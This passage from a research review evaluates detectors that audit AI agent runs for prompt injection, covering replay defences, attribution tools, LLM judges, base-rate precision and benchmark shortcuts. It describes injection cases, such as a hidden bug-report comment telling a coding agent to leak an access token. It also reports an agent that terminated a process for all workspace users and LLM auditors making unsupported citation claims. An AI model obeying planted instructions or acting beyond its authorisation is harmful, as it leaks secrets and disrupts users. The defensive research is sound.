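The tests also have few benign runs. With GPT-4o, AgentSentry intervened in two of 97 benign tasks (2.1%), and the 95% confidence interval extends to 7.25%. It did worse on a separate set of attacks that unfold over a longer period, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 matching benign runs.

Attackers who know how the test works can succeed much more often. He et al. gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The attacker succeeded at least once in 82.0% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard.

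In a similar test, 19 attacks worked without a defence and two still worked with AgentSentry. Both of those attacks stated a false recipient as fact and included no instruction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their replay can't establish whether a plausible value is true. The same limit applies to any test that removes instructions but leaves factual claims in place.

### Cost and reproducibility

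Reruns take extra time and computation because they repeat the agent's decisions, mostly on runs without an attack. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. AgentSentry increased the average duration of a benign run from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and multiplied its token use by 2.5. AttriGuard increased the average duration of runs under attack from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

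These systems are live defences, but an auditor could apply similar tests to a finished trace. During a replay, the model proposes tool calls but none are executed, so the auditor would not need the original mailbox or bank. The auditor would need the recorded observations, the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and access to the same version of the model.

Even then, the rerun may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the injection. In testing AttriGuard, He and colleagues used the least random settings and fixed seeds where possible but still saw occasional variation, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different backend configurations. Llama 3.3 70B was particularly unstable on long travel tasks. AttriGuard sometimes wrongly flagged its changing choices as the effect of an injection, and benign task completion on the travel suite fell by roughly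 20%.

Du and Chen treat replays as exact only if the model weights, software and environment are fixed and the replays run one at a time. Processing several requests together can change numerical rounding and therefore the output. For hosted models, they recommend repeating the replay and calculating a confidence interval for the effect.

Reruns that remove a suspected input need unchanged reruns as a control. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran one recorded incident twice without changes and twice with the suspected input removed. The incident didn't recur in any of the four reruns, so the experiment couldn't show whether the input had caused it. Without the two unchanged reruns, the result would have looked like evidence that the input was the cause.

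### Tracing a flagged action to its source

After an alarm, an auditor needs to find where the attack entered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that carries out the harm is usually not the step where the agent decided on it, so the harmful call may not reveal the entry point. DriftNet uses its trained step labels to look for the entry point, while other systems trace backwards from the suspicious output.

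*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores passages using a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. It averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage, because a few tokens carry most of the relevant attention and averaging over the whole passage works poorly. Attention can also spread across several passages that support the same output, such as duplicate injections, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the scores.

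On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, AttnTrace found injected instructions with precision and recall of 95%, compared with 80% for an earlier method, TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100 because it repeatedly changes the input and measures the effect. These precision and recall figures are for finding the malicious passages after someone has identified a bad output, so they aren't comparable with those of a detector that classifies whole runs.

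Attention weights are not available for most commercial models. When they are unavailable, Wang and colleagues analyse the text with an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The result describes what influenced the open model, which may not be what influenced the original agent.

AgentTracer works from the log instead. It first links the calls using the agent's recorded reasoning. It then works out what the user authorised from their request and general knowledge about operations, and checks each call's action, target and constraints against that. In the planted SSH key example, the user authorised uploading the software but not registering the key. AgentTracer traces the unauthorised calls back from the suspicious one to the web page that introduced them.

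In one test, AgentTracer located the entry point with 94.2% accuracy and reconstructed the attack path with 93.6% precision. Yao and colleagues built the attack logs from successful attacks in AgentDyn and InjecAgent, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how often AgentTracer would blame an injection for a suspicious but innocent action. They also argue that removing text and checking whether the outcome changes can flag too many possible causes, because a legitimate repository operation may affect whether the harmful call happens even though it contains no injection.

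### Right answers that the evidence doesn't support

Auditors may ask a language model to do this tracing, and its answer can be right even when the records it was given don't establish that answer. Yun and colleagues tested this on recorded AgentDojo banking runs. Before each tool call, the agents had to explain the action and list identifiers for the inputs they relied on.

In one run, the agent reads a bill and pays the account named in it, citing input "in-3". The log shows that the account number appeared in the bill, but the auditor needs the table that links identifiers to records to confirm that "in-3" refers to the bill. Without that table, the auditor should report that the citation can't be resolved.

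The researchers drew 64 cases from 96 candidate runs, without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which earlier records contained a particular value and which of those records the agent had cited. Answering the second question required the table in 28 cases.

| Investigator and evidence | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported claim |
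|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 |

Without the table, Sonnet located the value correctly in all 64 cases but made unsupported claims about the agent's citations in 26 of the 28. Of those claims, 22 happened to match the full record, so an evaluation that checked only whether the answer was right would have marked them correct. Asking a second model wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

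Replacing the identifiers with meaningless labels reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. A simple program that matched values and looked up identifiers answered or declined correctly in every case. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the table with the log and recording which evidence supports each finding. The cases cover only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, so the error rates may not hold elsewhere. Even a supported citation shows only which input the agent said it used, which may not be the one that caused its action.

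## How detectors compare when compromised runs are rare

The example detector that caught 90 of 100 compromised runs and flagged 10 of 100 clean ones had a precision of 90%, but only because the test contained as many compromised runs as clean ones. In a real audit, compromised runs are likely to be a small minority. Precision then depends on recall, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the attack prevalence π, which is the share of audited runs that are compromised. Correct flags make up π × recall of all runs, and false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR, so

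precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs are compromised. The detector flags 180 of the 200 compromised runs and 980 of the 9,800 clean ones, so its precision is 180 / 1,160, or about 16%. Its error rates haven't changed, but there are now 49 clean runs for every compromised one.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and Abbasi and colleagues apply it to agent traces. AUROC doesn't reflect the problem because it doesn't depend on how common compromised runs are.

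The table gives the precision of three detectors that all have 90% recall.

| False-positive rate | 50% of runs compromised | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 47% |

At 2% prevalence, better recall barely improves precision. Even if the first detector caught every compromised run, its precision would rise only from 16% to 17%. For half of its alerts to be real, its recall must be 49 times its false-positive rate. At 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1.8%.

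A small test can't establish a false-positive rate that low. AgentDojo has only 97 benign tasks, and a detector that ran once on each without a false alarm could still have a rate of up to 3% (the 95% upper bound). Ruling out a rate above 1.8% would take about 160 clean runs with no false alarms.

### Attack shares in published tests

Abbasi and colleagues examined the setup of eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that contained both kinds of run, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the runs. The example detector would have a precision of 64% at the bottom of that range and 98% at the top, so precision figures from different papers can't be compared directly. None of the evaluations varied the attack share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

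They then tested four simple detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset with step labels. Two are logistic regressions. One uses behavioural features, such as the number of steps and the length of the observations, and the other also uses how often the agent called each tool. The other two detectors are a small neural network that processes the tool calls in order and a classifier that uses the words in the full trace. The precision and alert figures assume that 2% of runs are compromised.

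| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) | 15 |

The detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but at this threshold it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. The word classifier's result deserves little weight because the program that generated AgentDrift left different wording in each kind of run.

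The precision figures depend on the chosen threshold, so the researchers also report a prevalence-weighted average precision. They use the formula to calculate precision at every possible threshold, then average the results, weighting each by the recall gained. At 2% prevalence, the detector with tool counts scores 0.232 and the sequence detector scores 0.382, compared with 0.022 for random scores.

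This calculation uses every compromised run in the test set. An earlier version of the study discarded compromised runs until they made up 2% of the test set, which made the confidence interval for the detector with tool counts about two and a half times as wide.

### The mix of clean runs

The false-positive rate is itself an average over different kinds of clean run. The detector with tool counts flags 11.8% of AgentDrift's benign runs but 38.7% of its hard negatives. Hard negatives make up 27% of the clean runs in the test, so the overall rate is

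0.73 × 11.8% + 0.27 × 38.7% ≈ 19%

The precision of a detector at a fixed threshold varies widely with the mix of clean runs. At 2% prevalence, precision is 11.7% if all the clean runs are benign, 7.6% with the test's own mix, and 3.9% if they are all hard negatives. Operators whose agents often do security work or send documents to outsiders will probably see precision closer to 3.9%.

Failed attacks can also cause false alarms, especially for agents that resist most injections. If an agent resists 49 of every 50 injections it reads, its log will contain 49 failed attacks for each compromised run. The detector with tool counts flags 21.8% of the failed attacks in AgentDrift, nearly twice its rate on benign runs.

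### AlignmentCheck at 2% prevalence

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck with its released prompt and its own decision rule. The clean runs are benign runs in AgentDojo and a mix of benign runs and hard negatives in AgentDrift.

| Judge model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
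| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Sonnet is a much better judge than Llama on AgentDojo but a worse one on AgentDrift, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't justify trusting the alerts elsewhere. Even the 32.0% is imprecise because it rests on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends from 20% to 59%. Before running the judge, the researchers predicted that this interval would stay below 50% on both benchmarks, which was true for Llama but not for Sonnet on AgentDojo.

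Refusals account for some of Sonnet's false alarms. Sonnet refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo runs, and the released software counts a missing answer as a flag. Without those refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8%.

The Llama judge also flagged 21.2% of the 4,987 unsuccessful attacks in the AgentDojo sample, the Sonnet judge flagged 6.3%, and a word classifier trained on other AgentDojo runs flagged 30.8%. A word classifier can score well on AgentDojo by detecting an injection, even if the agent ignored it. AlignmentCheck has an advantage on unsuccessful attacks because it doesn't receive the tool outputs, so the injected text can't directly trigger an alarm.

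### Why the same judge did better in another study

Copty and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, and their results are much better. With the 91.2% recall and the implied false-positive rate of 1.2% from their test, precision at 2% prevalence would be about 61%, compared with 9.6% and 32.0% in the study by Abbasi and colleagues. The two studies differ in several ways:

- **Judge model.** Copty's team used GPT-4o. The choice of model matters a great deal, since replacing Llama with Sonnet cut the false-positive rate on the same benign runs from 17.3% to 3.8%.
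- **Inputs.** GPT-4o saw the tool outputs, according to the paper. The other two models saw only the user's request, the tool names and the arguments, without the agent's reasoning.
- **Scoring.** GPT-4o gave a score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The released rule uses true-or-false answers, and a single "true" flags the run.
- **Clean runs.** Nearly all of the clean runs in the GPT-4o test were unsuccessful attacks, with only 97 benign runs among 8,056. The 17.3% and 3.8% are for benign runs only.

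The difference in clean runs can't be the main explanation, because the gap widens on unsuccessful attacks, which are the fairer comparison. Llama flagged 21.2% of these and Sonnet 6.3%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o. Abbasi and colleagues removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, which probably made their unsuccessful attacks harder to recognize as clean. The rest of the gap must come mostly from the judge model, the inputs and the scoring, and neither study separates their effects.

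The 61% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary work because it is calculated as if almost all of the other 98% of runs were failed attacks. In a real log, most runs would contain no attack.

### The detector families side by side

The next table recomputes precision at 2% prevalence for detectors from each family. "Derived" marks false-positive rates calculated from class counts, or from precision and recall, because the detector's paper doesn't report them. MELON and AgentSentry are live defences, so their "recall" is the share of otherwise successful attacks that they stopped with GPT-4o as the agent.

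| Detector | Suite | Clean runs | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules and provenance** | | | | | |
| Five approval rules | AgentDojo | 123 benign | 70.1% | 29.3% | 5% |
| Five approval rules | AgentDojo | 4,749 unsuccessful attacks | 70.1% | 19.8% (derived) | 7% |
| Unknown-payee rule | AgentDojo banking | 25 benign | 70.0% | 24.0% | 6% |
| AgentArmor | AgentDojo | Apparently include unsuccessful attacks | 93% | 2% | 49% |
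| **Trained detectors** | | | | | |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic triage agent | Benign | 96.3% | 3.3% (derived) | 37% |
| Agent-Sentry with XGBoost | Its own benchmark | Benign | 96.8% | 3.6% | 35% |
| Agent-Sentry with XGBoost | Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | Benign | 91.2% | 30.9% | 6% |
| DriftNet | AgentDrift | Benign, hard negatives and failed attacks | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% |
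| XGBoost on text embeddings | RAS-Eval | Benign | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
| **Language-model judges** | | | | | |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 392 benign | 90.0% | 17.3% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 392 benign | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |
| AlignmentCheck with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 7,959 unsuccessful attacks and 97 benign | 91.2% | 1.2% (derived) | 61% |
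| Profile judge with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 7,959 unsuccessful attacks and 97 benign | 93.3% | 9.1% (derived) | 17% |
| Two-stage auditor | OpenAgentSafety | 68 safe | 72.8% | 5.9% | 20% |
| **Causal tests** | | | | | |
| MELON | AgentDojo | 97 benign | 98.5% | 9.3% | 18% |
| AgentSentry | AgentDojo | 97 benign | 100% | 2.1% | 50% |

The tests differ in their attacks, labels and clean runs, so the table doesn't rank the detectors. Agent-Sentry appears at both 35% and 6%, and AlignmentCheck at 10%, 32% and 61%, so the test conditions and the judge model can matter more than the detector family. The recalculation also removes the effect of unusual shares of attacks in the original tests. XGBoost on text embeddings had a precision of about 99% in its own test, where 86% of runs were attacks, but its recalculated precision is about 21%.

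Most of the approval rules' alerts would be false alarms. With 10,000 runs and 2% prevalence, the rules would flag about 3,000 runs to find 140 compromised ones. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules for choosing which runs a person should review, not for blocking actions, but an analyst would still open about 21 runs for each compromised run found. They summarise each rule by dividing its detection rate by the rate at which it fires on benign runs. This ratio is 2.40 for the five rules together. Checking the payee's provenance raises it from 1.80 to 2.92 for payments, and checking the recipient raises it from 2.79 to 3.61 for emails. At 2% prevalence, the ratio would have to reach 49 for half of the alerts to be correct. Leong's rule about memory lookups followed by emails also produces mostly false alarms, with a precision of 3.85% at 1% prevalence.

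Four results have precision near or above 50%, but each has a weakness. DriftNet was tested on synthetic runs whose wording largely reveals the correct label. The GPT-4o version of AlignmentCheck was tested on very few benign runs. AgentArmor's evaluation used a language model to decide which attacks had succeeded. AgentSentry's false-positive rate is based on two interventions in 97 benign tasks, and at the upper end of its confidence interval (7.25%), precision would be 22%.

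The precision of the two-stage auditor, which uses rules to select actions for a judge, is uncertain because the test was small. The auditor raised 4 false alarms on 68 safe runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14% for its false-positive rate. That uncertainty alone puts its precision between roughly 9% and 39%. Its false-positive rate of 24.2% and recall of 78.0% on the validation runs would give a precision of only 6%.

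Based on the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report, dropping the rule that flags a run after three "suspicious" verdicts would raise precision on the test set to only about 23% and lower recall to 63.0%. None of these figures is specific to injections.

### Alerts that people checked at Snowflake

Evidence from detectors in daily use is scarce. The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged, looking at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

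| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved session were a real detection, only 8% of the alerts would be correct. Most of the false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to request it, and the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for that information.

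The detector is designed mainly to catch people who misuse an agent, not injected instructions, although in some confirmed cases the agent went beyond the user's request. Snowflake also cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions for review, so we can't tell from the review what the detector missed. The result is still what we would expect, since a detector with moderate error rates should produce mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare.

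In another post, Snowflake describes a two-stage version that gives a second model information about the user's role and authorisation. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the first stage found potentially risky activity by every participant. The system raised no alerts once it accounted for the scope of their authorised testing.

A separate trial covered about 12,000 runs by engineering staff. The system flagged three people. Further analysis confirmed that in one case an agent had acted on its own and terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a network scan.

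Snowflake now processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. Its false-positive rate must therefore be about 0.2% or lower, which is far better than that of most of the detectors in the table. However, if 2% of the runs were dangerous, the detector could catch at most a tenth of them. So either dangerous runs are much rarer than 2%, or the detector misses most of them. The post doesn't give a recall figure that would settle this.

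### How common injections are

The 2% prevalence used in these calculations is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues report results for prevalences from 1% to 10%, and stopped at 1% because their test set was too small to go lower. Measurements of planted text suggest that the true prevalence could be far lower for many agents.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Many had purposes other than hijacking an agent for gain. Across this and two smaller sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to identify AI visitors. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

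Few of the instructions worked. When 13 models summarised such pages, the smaller ones followed the instruction in at most 8% of trials with plain text. Compliance fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, did a similar search on GitHub, where software projects use agents to sort bug reports and review code. They looked for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers. Among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Projects had written two thirds of these to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items.

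These counts measure planted text, not compromised runs. Suppose an agent reads 100 randomly chosen GitHub items per run and follows 19% of the attacks it encounters, the rate Nakibly and Babo measured for one small, fast model. About one run in 170,000 would be compromised. The example detector, with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, would then raise about 19,000 false alarms for each compromised run it caught.

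Real attacks are often aimed at particular projects, however. More than half of the 43 targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields. In one case, an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained a hidden comment instructing the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token into a variable named like the agent's normal output. An agent that reads reports from strangers on a well-known project could face a much higher attack rate than the average. Hidden text addressed to AI, most of it harmless, also rose from 7.0 to 15.4 instances per million new reports and code changes in four months.

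The base-rate problem also affects searches for injections. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false positives. Many were ordinary English or security discussions that quoted an attack. Most of the initial matches in Google's scan of the public web were also harmless, including research papers and educational posts about prompt injection. Google filtered them with a language model and then human reviewers. The 32% rise in malicious injections comes from that scan, but Google doesn't publish the number of pages affected, so the prevalence can't be calculated from it.

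An operator can try to estimate prevalence from the detector's own alerts. The share of runs flagged is π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR, which rearranges to

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If the example detector flags 11.6% of runs, the estimate is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. But if its false-positive rate on the operator's own runs is 11.6% instead of 10%, the same alerts are consistent with no attacks. The estimate is therefore useful only if the operator has measured the false-positive rate on local runs, and that measurement has to be more precise when attacks are rarer.

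## Whether detectors carry over to new tools and benchmarks

Estimates of a detector's precision at a given prevalence assume that its recall and false-positive rate stay the same as when it was tested. Both rates may change if the audited agent does different tasks, uses different tools or reads text from different sources. Researchers can check for this by keeping some tasks, tools or whole benchmarks out of the training data and testing the detector on them.

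### New tasks

If evaluators split recorded runs at random, the same task usually appears in both the training and the test data. A detector can then score well by recognising the task. In RAS-Eval, for example, tasks use different subsets of 34 tools, so the tool names help identify the task. Zavrak trained a graph network once with a random split and once with a task-disjoint split, in which no test task appears in the training data.

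| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (tool names, a number derived from the arguments, response length) | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Most of the metadata detector's apparent performance came from memorizing tasks. The embeddings also scored ten points lower on new tasks, but they were still strongly predictive.

Abbasi and colleagues found no such drop on AgentDrift, where a logistic regression that used only tool counts had an AUROC of 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on a task-disjoint split, which tests on new tasks. But all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so the new tasks involved no new tools. DriftNet's F1 of 0.983 comes from the same task-disjoint split, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar tools either.

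### Tool coverage

Abbasi and colleagues measure how familiar a test set's tools are by its tool coverage, κ. This is the share of tool calls whose tool also appears in the benign training runs:

κ = Σᵣ Σₜ 1[tool(r, t) ∈ V] / Σᵣ m(r)

Here V is the set of tools in the benign training runs, tool(r, t) is the tool that the agent called at step t of run r, and m(r) is the number of calls in run r. The bracket equals 1 if the tool is in V and 0 otherwise. If a test set has two runs of four and six calls, and seven of the ten calls use tools in V, κ is 0.7. Because κ counts calls, a single new tool that the agent uses constantly can lower it a lot.

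The researchers hid the names of randomly chosen tools in AgentDrift's test runs to see what happens as coverage falls. They left everything else unchanged, so any effect comes from the missing names and not from new kinds of work. The table shows the two extremes. The thresholds come from the training data.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
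|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three models reverses between full tool coverage, where the sequence model is best, and zero coverage, where it is worst. The behaviour-only model has no inputs for individual tools, so its results don't change. The lines cross between 78% and 48% coverage, so the more elaborate models lose their advantage when about half of an agent's calls go to new tools. An operator who chose a detector from the full-coverage results could easily pick the wrong one for an agent that uses many new tools.

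### Inputs that training never reached

The two models fail for similar reasons. The model that uses tool counts has one input for each tool in its training data. If a run uses only new tools, all of these inputs are zero, which almost never happened in training. The model still rescales them and multiplies them by its learned weights, which adds the same constant to the score of every such run and pushes it towards "compromised". When the researchers held out whole domains, this constant was between 1.65 and 1.90 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by about five to seven.

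A constant can't change how the runs rank. The ranking gets worse because only the behavioural features still vary, and the model learned their weights in combination with the tool counts. Used alone, those weights work less well than weights learned without tool counts.

The sequence model replaces each unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown tool" token. No training run contains that token, so the model learns nothing about it. Clean runs from held-out domains scored an average of 6.5 log-odds higher than clean training runs. In the ordinary test, the difference was 0.5.

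The remedy is to hide tool names at random during training, a form of dropout. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown token with 20% probability. The sequence model's AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. Its performance on familiar tools did not fall, with an AUROC of 0.943. For the model with tool counts, they added a second copy of the training data with all the counts set to zero. The model then ranked runs almost exactly as the behaviour-only model does.

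Dropout fixes the fault, but the behaviour-only model still has a higher AUROC than the sequence model when every name is hidden, so the sequence model isn't the best choice for new tools.

### Holding out a whole domain

AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, so a detector trained on four of them has zero coverage on the fifth. The next table gives the range of AUROCs across the five held-out domains.

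| Detector | AUROC on held-out domains |
|---|---|
| Sequence of calls | 0.639 to 0.736 |
| Sequence of calls, with dropout | 0.747 to 0.870 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.739 to 0.862 |
| Behaviour only | 0.792 to 0.896 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.829 to 0.925 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.904 to 0.959 |
| Words in the trace | 0.980 to 0.996 |

The rebuilt DriftNet treats a tool's name as ordinary text, so it can still use a name that was absent from its training data. This probably helps it carry over to new tools, but both its score and the word classifier's may also reflect wording that AgentDrift's generator used in every domain.

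The reversal may be less common outside AgentDrift, because new domains elsewhere seldom replace every tool at once. Abbasi and colleagues held out AgentDojo's suites one at a time and found that adding tool counts did not consistently make the behavioural model worse.

Judges and rules depend on tool names too. Hiding every tool name lowered AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765 with the Llama model. This test is harsher than a real change of tools, because a new tool usually has a name that a language model can interpret. The approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues classify tools by keyword, and their keyword list correctly classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools. Such a rule could miss a new tool with an uninformative name.

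### Thresholds that stop working

A detector can still rank runs well after its threshold has become useless. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. But if all the scores rise, many more clean runs exceed a fixed threshold.

Untrained inputs raised the sequence model's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 73.7%, but errors can also rise in new domains without them. The rebuilt DriftNet has no untrained inputs and ranked runs well in every held-out domain, yet its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in the medical domain, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. A rate of 10.6% is far too high when only 2% of runs are compromised. In banking and email, DriftNet's scores shifted in the opposite direction, and recall fell from about 80% in the ordinary test to 34.5% and 62.0%.

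An operator with no labelled runs might reset the threshold so that the detector flags the same share of runs as before. This controls how many alerts an analyst receives, but it doesn't improve how the detector ranks runs. Abbasi and colleagues tried it with 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain. For the model with tool counts, the average false-positive rate fell from at least 50.3% to between 21.7% and 31.2%. But at an assumed prevalence of 2%, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12.3% and 27.3%.

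### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

A new benchmark changes much more than the tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic runs and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
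|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the trace | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance at separating AgentDojo's compromised runs from its benign ones. The detector with tool counts, at its original threshold, flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of compromised runs.

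New tools probably don't fully explain the failure, because the behaviour-only model failed too. It has no inputs for individual tools and uses their names only to spot words such as "send" or "delete". The right-hand column also shows that AgentDojo's runs can be classified. For the last three designs, the features work on AgentDojo, but what the detector learned from AgentDrift doesn't carry over. This is less clear for the behaviour-only model, since its features are fairly weak on AgentDojo even when it is trained there.

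The result also depends on which runs count as clean. If the 4,987 unsuccessful attacks are counted as clean along with the benign runs, the AUROCs of the transferred detectors rise to between 0.572 and 0.645, because the detectors give unsuccessful attacks lower scores than benign runs. A study that reported only this mixture would have concluded that the detectors transfer weakly, and missed that they can't recognise benign runs.

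AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did far better. Its AUROC on the same AgentDojo runs was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both stayed above 0.91 when unsuccessful attacks were included. Meta tested the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with those tasks in mind, so the result could be somewhat optimistic. A high AUROC also doesn't make the alerts usable when attacks are rare, as the judge's precision at 2% prevalence shows.

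The evidence covers transfer in one direction between two benchmarks, with only 392 benign runs on the AgentDojo side. The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and in whether an agent really ran, so the experiment doesn't show which difference causes the failure. It also tested simple detectors and one reconstruction, not the published systems. The failure is still a serious warning, because an operator's own logs will usually differ from a benchmark in several of these ways.

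### Learning the benchmark's wording

The word classifier scores nearly perfectly within each benchmark but fails when moved from one benchmark to another, which suggests that it learned each benchmark's wording. The attacks in AgentDojo come from a few templates. Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five fixed strings in 99.6% of compromised runs and none of them in benign runs. A rule that just searches for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the trained classifier.

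Such a rule detects the attack and not its success. The same strings appear in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks. For a rule with only two possible scores, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, so on compromised runs against unsuccessful attacks it would be

(1 + 0.996 − 0.947) / 2 ≈ 0.52

That is barely better than guessing.

AgentDrift's shortcuts come from its generator, which used a separate prompt for each kind of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace much of the repeated wording to the single worked example in each prompt. Even the token "2026" helps tell the kinds of run apart, since it occurs in 74.2% of benign training runs and 84.8% of failed attacks, but in 4.6% of successful attacks and none of the hard negatives.

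Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend that evaluators mask the attackers' domains and the dollar amounts, and replace names and addresses with placeholders. These precautions are sensible but probably don't go far enough. Abbasi and colleagues tried masking details of the invented worlds, anonymising names and removing digits, and each step changed the word classifier's AUROC by at most 0.001. The clues are spread over too many words for a short list of replacements to remove them.

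A near-perfect published score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises hijacked behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the detector used a shortcut. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain write that their DriftNet results establish nothing about other generators or real traffic, and the rebuilt version's fall from 0.998 on AgentDrift to 0.481 on AgentDojo supports that caution.

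AlignmentCheck doesn't receive the observations, so it can't rely on AgentDojo's attack strings. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. That may be why the judge transfers, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

### Similar failures in filters and probes

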